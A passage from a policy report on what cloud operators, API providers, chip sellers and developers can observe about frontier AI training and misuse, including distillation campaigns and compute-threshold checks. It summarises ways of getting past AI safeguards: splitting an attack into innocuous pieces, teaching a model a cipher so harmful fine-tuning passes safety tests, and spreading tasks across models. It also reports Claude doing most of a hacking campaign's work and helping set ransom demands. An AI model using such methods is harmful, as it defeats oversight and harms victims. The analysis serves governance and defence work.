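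Under the change, a regulator who asked OpenAI about an alert could learn that it concerned, say, a severe cyber risk, but would have to ask the customer for the text.

Google has another way to compare requests, for a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Its software turns prompts and answers into anonymised "shingles", a term that normally means short, overlapping runs of words. Prompts built from one template share many shingles, so software can find near-copies in a large amount of text without anyone reading it. An attacker could reduce the number of matches by having a model rewrite every prompt from scratch.

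### Two cases from the threat reports

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on some accounts. Over the next ten days it worked out what the users were doing, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, at times making several requests a second.

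The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences, and had given it the attack in small pieces that could each pass for legitimate work. The speed and the number of targets showed that it was not a legitimate test. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical details that would let them check its account. The ten days cover only the investigation, and the hackers must have started some time before it.

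The second case comes from an OpenAI report of February 2026. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also described a much larger operation against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

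The user's own requests revealed the operation, and OpenAI's investigators matched some of the descriptions to real posts online. OpenAI published its findings about four months after the refused request. It learned a lot from this one account only because someone had an American company's chatbot edit confidential reports, and a more careful official would have left no trace in OpenAI's records.

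### Distillation: training seen by the supplier

API providers can see some of other developers' training, because the queries they receive are sometimes part of it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

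This is what Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing through resold accounts in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the details:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other models' answers | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |
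| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer | Request details that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request details, and timing that matched its product plans |

The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, so each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A programmer could send that many in a few weeks. Anthropic also describes the individual prompts as harmless, including one that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompts became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow ability.

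Anthropic doesn't say when each campaign began, so we don't know how long it took to notice them. But it saw MiniMax collecting training data almost as it happened, and detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The cloud operator whose chips MiniMax used would have had much more trouble noticing. If each of the 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the dataset would be 26 billion tokens long. To train a model with 100 billion weights on it once would take:

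6 × 100 billion weights × 26 billion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

That is about one six-thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>, far too little to trigger a reporting rule based on compute. The cloud operator would know more about the rest of the project, including how many chips MiniMax had rented. Anthropic could see which abilities MiniMax wanted to copy, but not how the finished model turned out or how much the copied answers had contributed to it.

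Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations because it competes with the companies and cites their behaviour in support of American export controls. Its accusations have grown. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers in June 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had made 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of a Hacker News report, puts a single Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges.

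Other providers and the American government have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers. In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies that they said had been extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

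Some distillation would be nearly impossible for a provider to detect. ClawBeat mentions developers who bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Those conversations would have reached Claude as real users' genuine requests, indistinguishable from the rest of its traffic.

### Fine-tuning services

Some API providers also train models for their customers. A company that wants answers in its house style, for example, can upload a few thousand questions with ideal answers. The provider then fine-tunes a copy of its model on them and runs the result for that customer.

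The provider has the training data, the number of weights and the number of tokens, so it can calculate the compute exactly. It can also test the finished model. A cloud operator renting machines to the same customer would normally have none of this information and no way to test the model. If the customer training a model on DNA had used a fine-tuning service instead of renting 512 chips, the provider would have held the DNA sequences in its own file store.

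OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them, and excludes both from zero retention. A law firm with a zero-retention contract would therefore lose that protection for any documents it used to fine-tune a model.

Providers may choose to learn less than they could. When customers fine-tune models on its cloud, Microsoft tests those models for harmful answers but records only whether each one is fit to deploy. A regulator couldn't later learn from that record what a rejected model had done.

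Customers can also disguise the data. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to teach GPT-4 a cipher, then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers written in that cipher. Each training example looked innocuous. The finished model passed safety tests because it behaved normally in plain English, but it followed harmful instructions in the cipher 99% of the time. A provider can therefore have the data without understanding it. Still, unlike a cloud operator with only power readings, a provider that finds thousands of lines of apparent gibberish has a reason to ask questions.

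### Models sold through another company's cloud

Customers can buy many models from Amazon, Microsoft or Google as well as from the developer. The contract determines who runs the model and who may keep or read the queries:

| Model and where the customer buys it | Who handles the queries | Does the developer receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Foundry | Microsoft | No |
| Claude on Microsoft's Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |
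| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | The companies' pages disagree |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |

"Yes" means that the queries reach systems under the developer's control, where its own retention rules apply, including any zero-retention contract.

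A customer could easily confuse these services. Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS both offer Claude on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon handles the data on Bedrock and Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform. On Foundry, Microsoft promises that prompts to OpenAI's models are not available to OpenAI, and any human reviewers are Microsoft employees. For Claude on Foundry, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged content can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic's safety staff, even when the customer has chosen the version of Claude hosted in that cloud.

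The terms can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic. Amazon no longer sends them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Amazon keeps no traffic for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

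For OpenAI's models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. Amazon also gives customers who are eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards zero retention on some Fable models until the end of 2026, while Anthropic finishes the new system. Until then, nobody can compare those customers' requests over time on Bedrock, although Anthropic introduced retention for these models because it considered such comparisons necessary.

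Google tells customers using the version of Claude it manages that Anthropic requires them to share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic says that the data stays in Google's environment. Google's page may describe an older arrangement, as Amazon's did, but a customer reading both companies' statements couldn't be sure who had its prompts.

When a developer sells access to its models through cloud companies, the evidence of misuse is split between the developer and those companies. Anthropic says the resellers behind the distillation campaigns spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. Anthropic can't search the queries that a cloud company handles, so it has to tell that company what pattern to look for. It says it now shares technical indicators with cloud operators, other developers and the authorities.

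### What happens outside the provider's service

The provider knows what answer it gave the law firm, but not whether the firm relied on it, corrected it or ignored it. The same is true of a phishing email or malicious code. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back.

A provider can observe more when a model works as an agent, because the customer's software sends the model the result of each action so that it can decide what to do next. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude had helped choose which data to take and how much to demand, so Anthropic's records covered much of the crime. As customers hand more of their work to agents, providers will be able to observe more of what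 happens after a model answers.

When a task is split between providers, each receives only part of it, and that part may be harmless. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested a version of this in 2024. They had a weak model with few safeguards break up a request for insecure code, send the difficult but harmless parts to a stronger model, and assemble the results. Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus together produced the insecure code 43% of the time, while neither did so more than 3% of the time alone. The company running the stronger model would have found nothing objectionable in its logs. The American agencies say that Chinese developers likewise spread their distillation over several providers so that no single one would detect it.

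If a model's weights are public, there may be no API provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no other company receives the prompts. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger runs on a single data-centre GPU and the smaller on a good laptop. If a customer runs one on a rented chip, the cloud operator knows how many chip-hours they used, but running one on a laptop creates no billing record. The website that hosts the weights can count downloads, but it can't tell from them how many people use the model, because one copy may serve thousands of people or never be run.

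A provider may also choose to record less when a model's weights are public. Amazon's rule about keeping flagged traffic to OpenAI's models doesn't apply to gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Amazon doesn't explain the exemption, but one possible reason is that a customer who wanted to avoid monitoring could run gpt-oss elsewhere.

Distillation can move a model's abilities out of its provider's view in the same way. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have published model weights. If Claude's answers helped train those models, Anthropic may have seen the questions that produced the training data, but it can't see what people ask the resulting models. The status reports that OpenAI found described staff using Chinese models on their own machines, and OpenAI knew this only because someone had pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

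## What the four views show together

A regulator learns most from a company's records by comparing them with another company's. A hypothetical training run shows what such comparisons can reveal and why regulators can rarely make them.

### One training run on two clouds

A developer wants 40,000 H100s for 90 days. Neither of its cloud operators has that many free, so it rents 20,000 from Cloud A and 20,000 from Cloud B. Each half trains a copy of the same model on its own share of the data, and once an hour the developer's software merges the two copies. The chips reach 34% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers:

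40,000 chips × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second × 0.34 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The model has 500 billion weights and the developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so counting by weights and tokens gives the same total. Another company then sells API access to the model. It runs the model on 5,000 more H100s from Cloud A and pays the developer a share of the revenue.

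Nobody split this run to avoid a rule. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and has built software to distribute its work among their chips. The arrangement lowers its costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

Each company's records would fit at least one false account of what happened:

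| Company | What its records show | A false account that would fit them | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | 60,000 H100s sold for Cloud A and 50,000 for Cloud B, through server makers | Every chip reached the cloud that ordered it | The clouds' inventories |
| Cloud A | 20,000 chips rented to the developer for 90 days, about 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations; later, 5,000 chips rented to the API provider | The whole training run took 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Cloud B's bill |
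| Cloud B | The same 90-day rental, with hourly transfers to and from Cloud A | The transfers were backups | Cloud A's chip readings, which show training in step with Cloud B's |
| Developer | Code, data, test results, both clouds' bills and the full 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Nobody has used the model to write malicious software | The API provider's log of flagged queries |
| API provider | 60 billion tokens a day, listed by account | Its customers are the model's only users | The developer's logs of its own staff using the model |

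Cloud A could not use its invoice alone to rule out a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because 20,000 chips at full speed could do 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 90 days. Cloud A's estimate falls to 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> only when it measures how much of the chips' capacity was used. Better measurement would therefore convince each operator that the customer was well below the threshold, even though the run as a whole was above it.

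The hourly transfers are the best clue either cloud operator has. At two bytes per weight, each transfer moves a terabyte in each direction, which adds up to about 2,160 terabytes each way over the 90 days. Operators meter this traffic, but they would have to ask the customer what it was for.

The split would make no difference to the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which either half exceeds.

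### Checking one record against another

Accelerators have serial numbers, so a regulator could compare the server makers' shipping lists with each cloud's inventory. If the lists show 60,000 chips going to Cloud A and its inventory contains 57,000, someone has to account for the other 3,000. If the same serial number appears in two data centres' inventories, at least one inventory is wrong, which a simple count would miss. The comparison works only if the shipping lists are complete, and in the Megaspeed audit the list of indirect sales apparently was not. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry to which companies would have to report every sale or transfer of an advanced chip, backed by spot checks at data centres.

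The regulator could compare the training compute the developer declares with the cloud operators' bills. The two bills total 86.4 million chip-hours, enough for at most 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, so the regulator would notice if the developer declared more.

It is harder to catch a developer that declares too little. Suppose this developer declared 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and said it had used the rest for experiments, which would be believable because developers run many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) mentions an earlier estimate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments. The bills alone couldn't disprove the developer's claim. The clouds' chip readings might, because 90 days of steady, matching activity at both sites would not look like a series of experiments.

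Records can also leave a close case undecided even when nobody has falsified them. If the chips had reached 32% of their peak instead of 34%, the total would have been 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under the threshold. The regulator would need the developer's figures for weights and tokens to settle the question.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes a comparison like this for real companies. It estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 in two ways. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed would run the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, and its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year implies about 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, considering how many assumptions each requires.

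The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Epoch AI offers several innocent explanations, including that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity. A gap of this size would give a regulator reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had lied.

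Once the model is on sale, the regulator could compare the tokens that the API provider bills for with the chips it rents. At two operations per weight, each token takes 10<sup>12</sup> operations:

60 billion tokens × 10<sup>12</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day

5,000 chips × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day at full speed

The chips would be running at about 14% of their peak, which is plausible because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading weights from memory. If the provider reported 6 billion tokens, the figure would be 1.4%, and the chips would be almost idle or doing work the provider had not reported. If it reported 600 billion, the chips could not have done all the work. The provider would have to be running the model somewhere else as well, or avoiding a lot of computation by reusing earlier results.

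### What keeps the records apart

Most of the records for these comparisons already exist, including shipping lists, inventories, bills and, in Europe, developers' own compute estimates. But they belong to different companies, and no regulator routinely collects them all. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of verifying the compute figures developers reported.

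*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to combine the clouds' records. Each cloud would report its large workloads to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. The body would add up one customer's workloads if they ran one after another, or if they ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total passed the legal threshold. Clouds would start reporting at about a hundredth of that threshold, so that the parts of a large run would still be reported. In the invented case, both clouds would report their halves, the hourly transfers would link them, and the sum would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

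Seferis and Fist have not tried the method on real cloud records. It assumes that both clouds can recognise the same customer. If the developer rented from Cloud B through a subsidiary or a reseller, the central body might receive two different codes and never add the halves together. The method also assumes that each cloud correctly classifies the work on its own machines, as Rahman and Tajdari point out.

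Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten clouds can host frontier training, although they say the exact number isn't important. The assumption looks doubtful for a run of this size. Each half of the run uses 20,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million by the end of 2025, about 650 times as many. Many companies could therefore host one half, and the method would miss any that didn't report. The newest and largest runs need far more chips, so fewer companies could host them.

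Trade secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing, because the combined bills would give competitors a clearer idea of the developer's plans. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. At present, each of them can learn directly only about the work it hosts. If they shared records, they would also learn about the work Anthropic had placed elsewhere.

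Competition law gives clouds a reason not to exchange records directly. Cloud A and Cloud B are rivals, and telling each other what a shared customer buys could help them coordinate prices. Heim and colleagues mention this risk when they suggest that clouds exchange information about training runs. Reporting separately to a regulator should avoid most of the problem, as long as the regulator doesn't pass one cloud's figures to the other.

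Privacy law is much less of an obstacle to sharing bills and chip counts than to sharing the API provider's logs, which may contain the names and medical details of people who never dealt with the developer. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection rules protect individuals and usually place fewer limits on information about companies. The regulator needs only a daily token total to compare tokens with chips, so it doesn't have to see any queries. In the United States, the constitutional objections in *Compute Monitoring* also mainly concern access to customers' data.

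Borders complicate all of this. If Cloud B's data centre were in Europe, an American order for its records might conflict with European law. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Governments also worry about what other governments would do with the records. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and a 2022 American order that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that a cloud could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some of the information. This would work for a developer in France or Japan, but not for one in China.

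### The argument for the cloud operator's view

If a regulator could have only one company's records, there is a good argument for choosing the cloud operator's:

1. Developers do their frontier work on rented chips.
2. Cloud operators already know who their large customers are and how much compute they use.
3. Operators are independent of developers, so they have little reason to misreport.
4. Operators can tell what kind of work is running without reading code or data.
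5. Therefore, operators can give the best account of frontier AI that any single kind of company can offer.

The claim about rented chips is about half true. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use | Where it mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
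| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48% of the total. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The division between renters and owners is becoming less clear. SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and Google, while Anthropic has begun to lease data centres under its Anthropic Direct programme. According to Forlini, Anthropic's partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the sites. They would therefore still know how many machines were there, but might not keep the detailed usage records that a cloud operator does.

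Cloud operators know a lot about their largest direct customers but less about anyone who rents through a reseller. They know only the volume on their own machines, so neither cloud operator in the invented case knows the total.

It can also be unclear whose compute an operator should count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for that compute. Anthropic does pay when cloud companies run Claude for their customers. A regulator that added up each developer's cloud bills would count this work for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

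The claim of independence is the weakest. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon had committed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their customers. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

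These investments buy limited influence. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". But an investor without votes still loses money if a regulator delays the company's next model. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that close partnerships like these create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

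On the other hand, Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and with one another, so a cloud operator might want a customer's false declaration exposed. Falsifying a bill would also be risky, because the payment appears in both the operator's and the customer's accounts, and at $2 per chip-hour each cloud in the example would charge roughly $86 million. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect how closely an operator looks. For example, Cloud B can choose not to ask about the hourly transfers without falsifying anything.

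The claim about the kind of work is better supported by the classifier experiments, though they used far fewer chips. Even a cloud operator that correctly labels 20,000 chips as "training" can't tell from that label that another cloud has the other half of the run.

The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, when a developer rents its chips, the operator has the best record of who used how much compute, apart from the developer's own records. A regulator that relied only on operators with outside customers would miss about half of the frontier.

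### The arguments for the developer and the chip seller

In the invented case, only the developer knows the full size of the run. It also knows what data it used, why it trained the model and how the model did in tests. If every company were honest and well organised, the regulator would need to ask only the developer about the training. But the developer has the most to lose from an honest answer, and it may not know what its own models are doing, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack on Hugging Face showed. Outside evaluators reduce this problem, but they depend on the developer for access.

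The argument for the chip seller is that it supplies both owners and renters, so it has records of Meta's and SpaceX's Nvidia chips as well as those in the clouds. It may also know about some of its customers' customers. In its annual report, Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

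A seller's records are good for estimating the most computing that a company or country could do. They are much less useful for finding frontier training because, as Epoch AI notes, most AI compute probably goes to other work. They also leave out chips that companies design for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own TPUs. Nvidia has no sales records for those TPUs, which make up about 19% of the world's total.

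### When one company has several of the records

Combining roles gives a company a fuller view but leaves fewer independent records to check it against. If Cloud A designed its own chips, ran the API and owned part of the developer, it could trace a customer's query to the chip that processed it, which none of the separate companies could do.

The regulator would be worse off, because the serial numbers, inventory, token counts and records of inference capacity would all come from Cloud A. Only the comparison between declared training compute and cloud bills would still involve two companies, and one of them would own a share of the other. Google is in much the same position with Anthropic. It designs TPUs, rents them to Anthropic, sells access to Claude and has invested in the company. Records from Anthropic's other cloud providers would be especially valuable because Google doesn't produce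 them.

### Three changes to the case

Suppose first that the developer owns its data centre. There are then no cloud bills, which would have been the best independent record of use. The chip seller's records become more useful, because the buyer is now also the user. A regulator could still calculate the same upper limit from the number of chips. The power company would also know about the site. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts per H100, which includes the rest of the server and other equipment, the computers would need about 58 megawatts. But Ansari warns that power consumption alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other large computing jobs, such as climate simulations. Heim and colleagues think that regulators may need whistleblowers or direct inspections when a developer runs its own machines.

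If the developer rents its chips but keeps the model for its own staff, there is no API provider, and no outside company has a record of what people ask the model. Both clouds still have billing records from the training. If the developer also rents the 5,000 chips to run the model, Cloud A can probably tell that they are doing inference and that little data is going to the public internet, which would suggest internal use. Only the developer's logs would show whether the model is summarising meetings or designing its successor.

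Finally, the developer could publish the weights. The training records wouldn't change, so a regulator could still add the two clouds' bills together. Outsiders could count the 500 billion weights and test the model without asking permission, although they would still need the number of training tokens to calculate the compute. But, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss, nobody could collect all the queries. Users could also modify their copies, so the developer's test results might not describe the version that people were using. Seferis and Fist note that researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from open-weight models.
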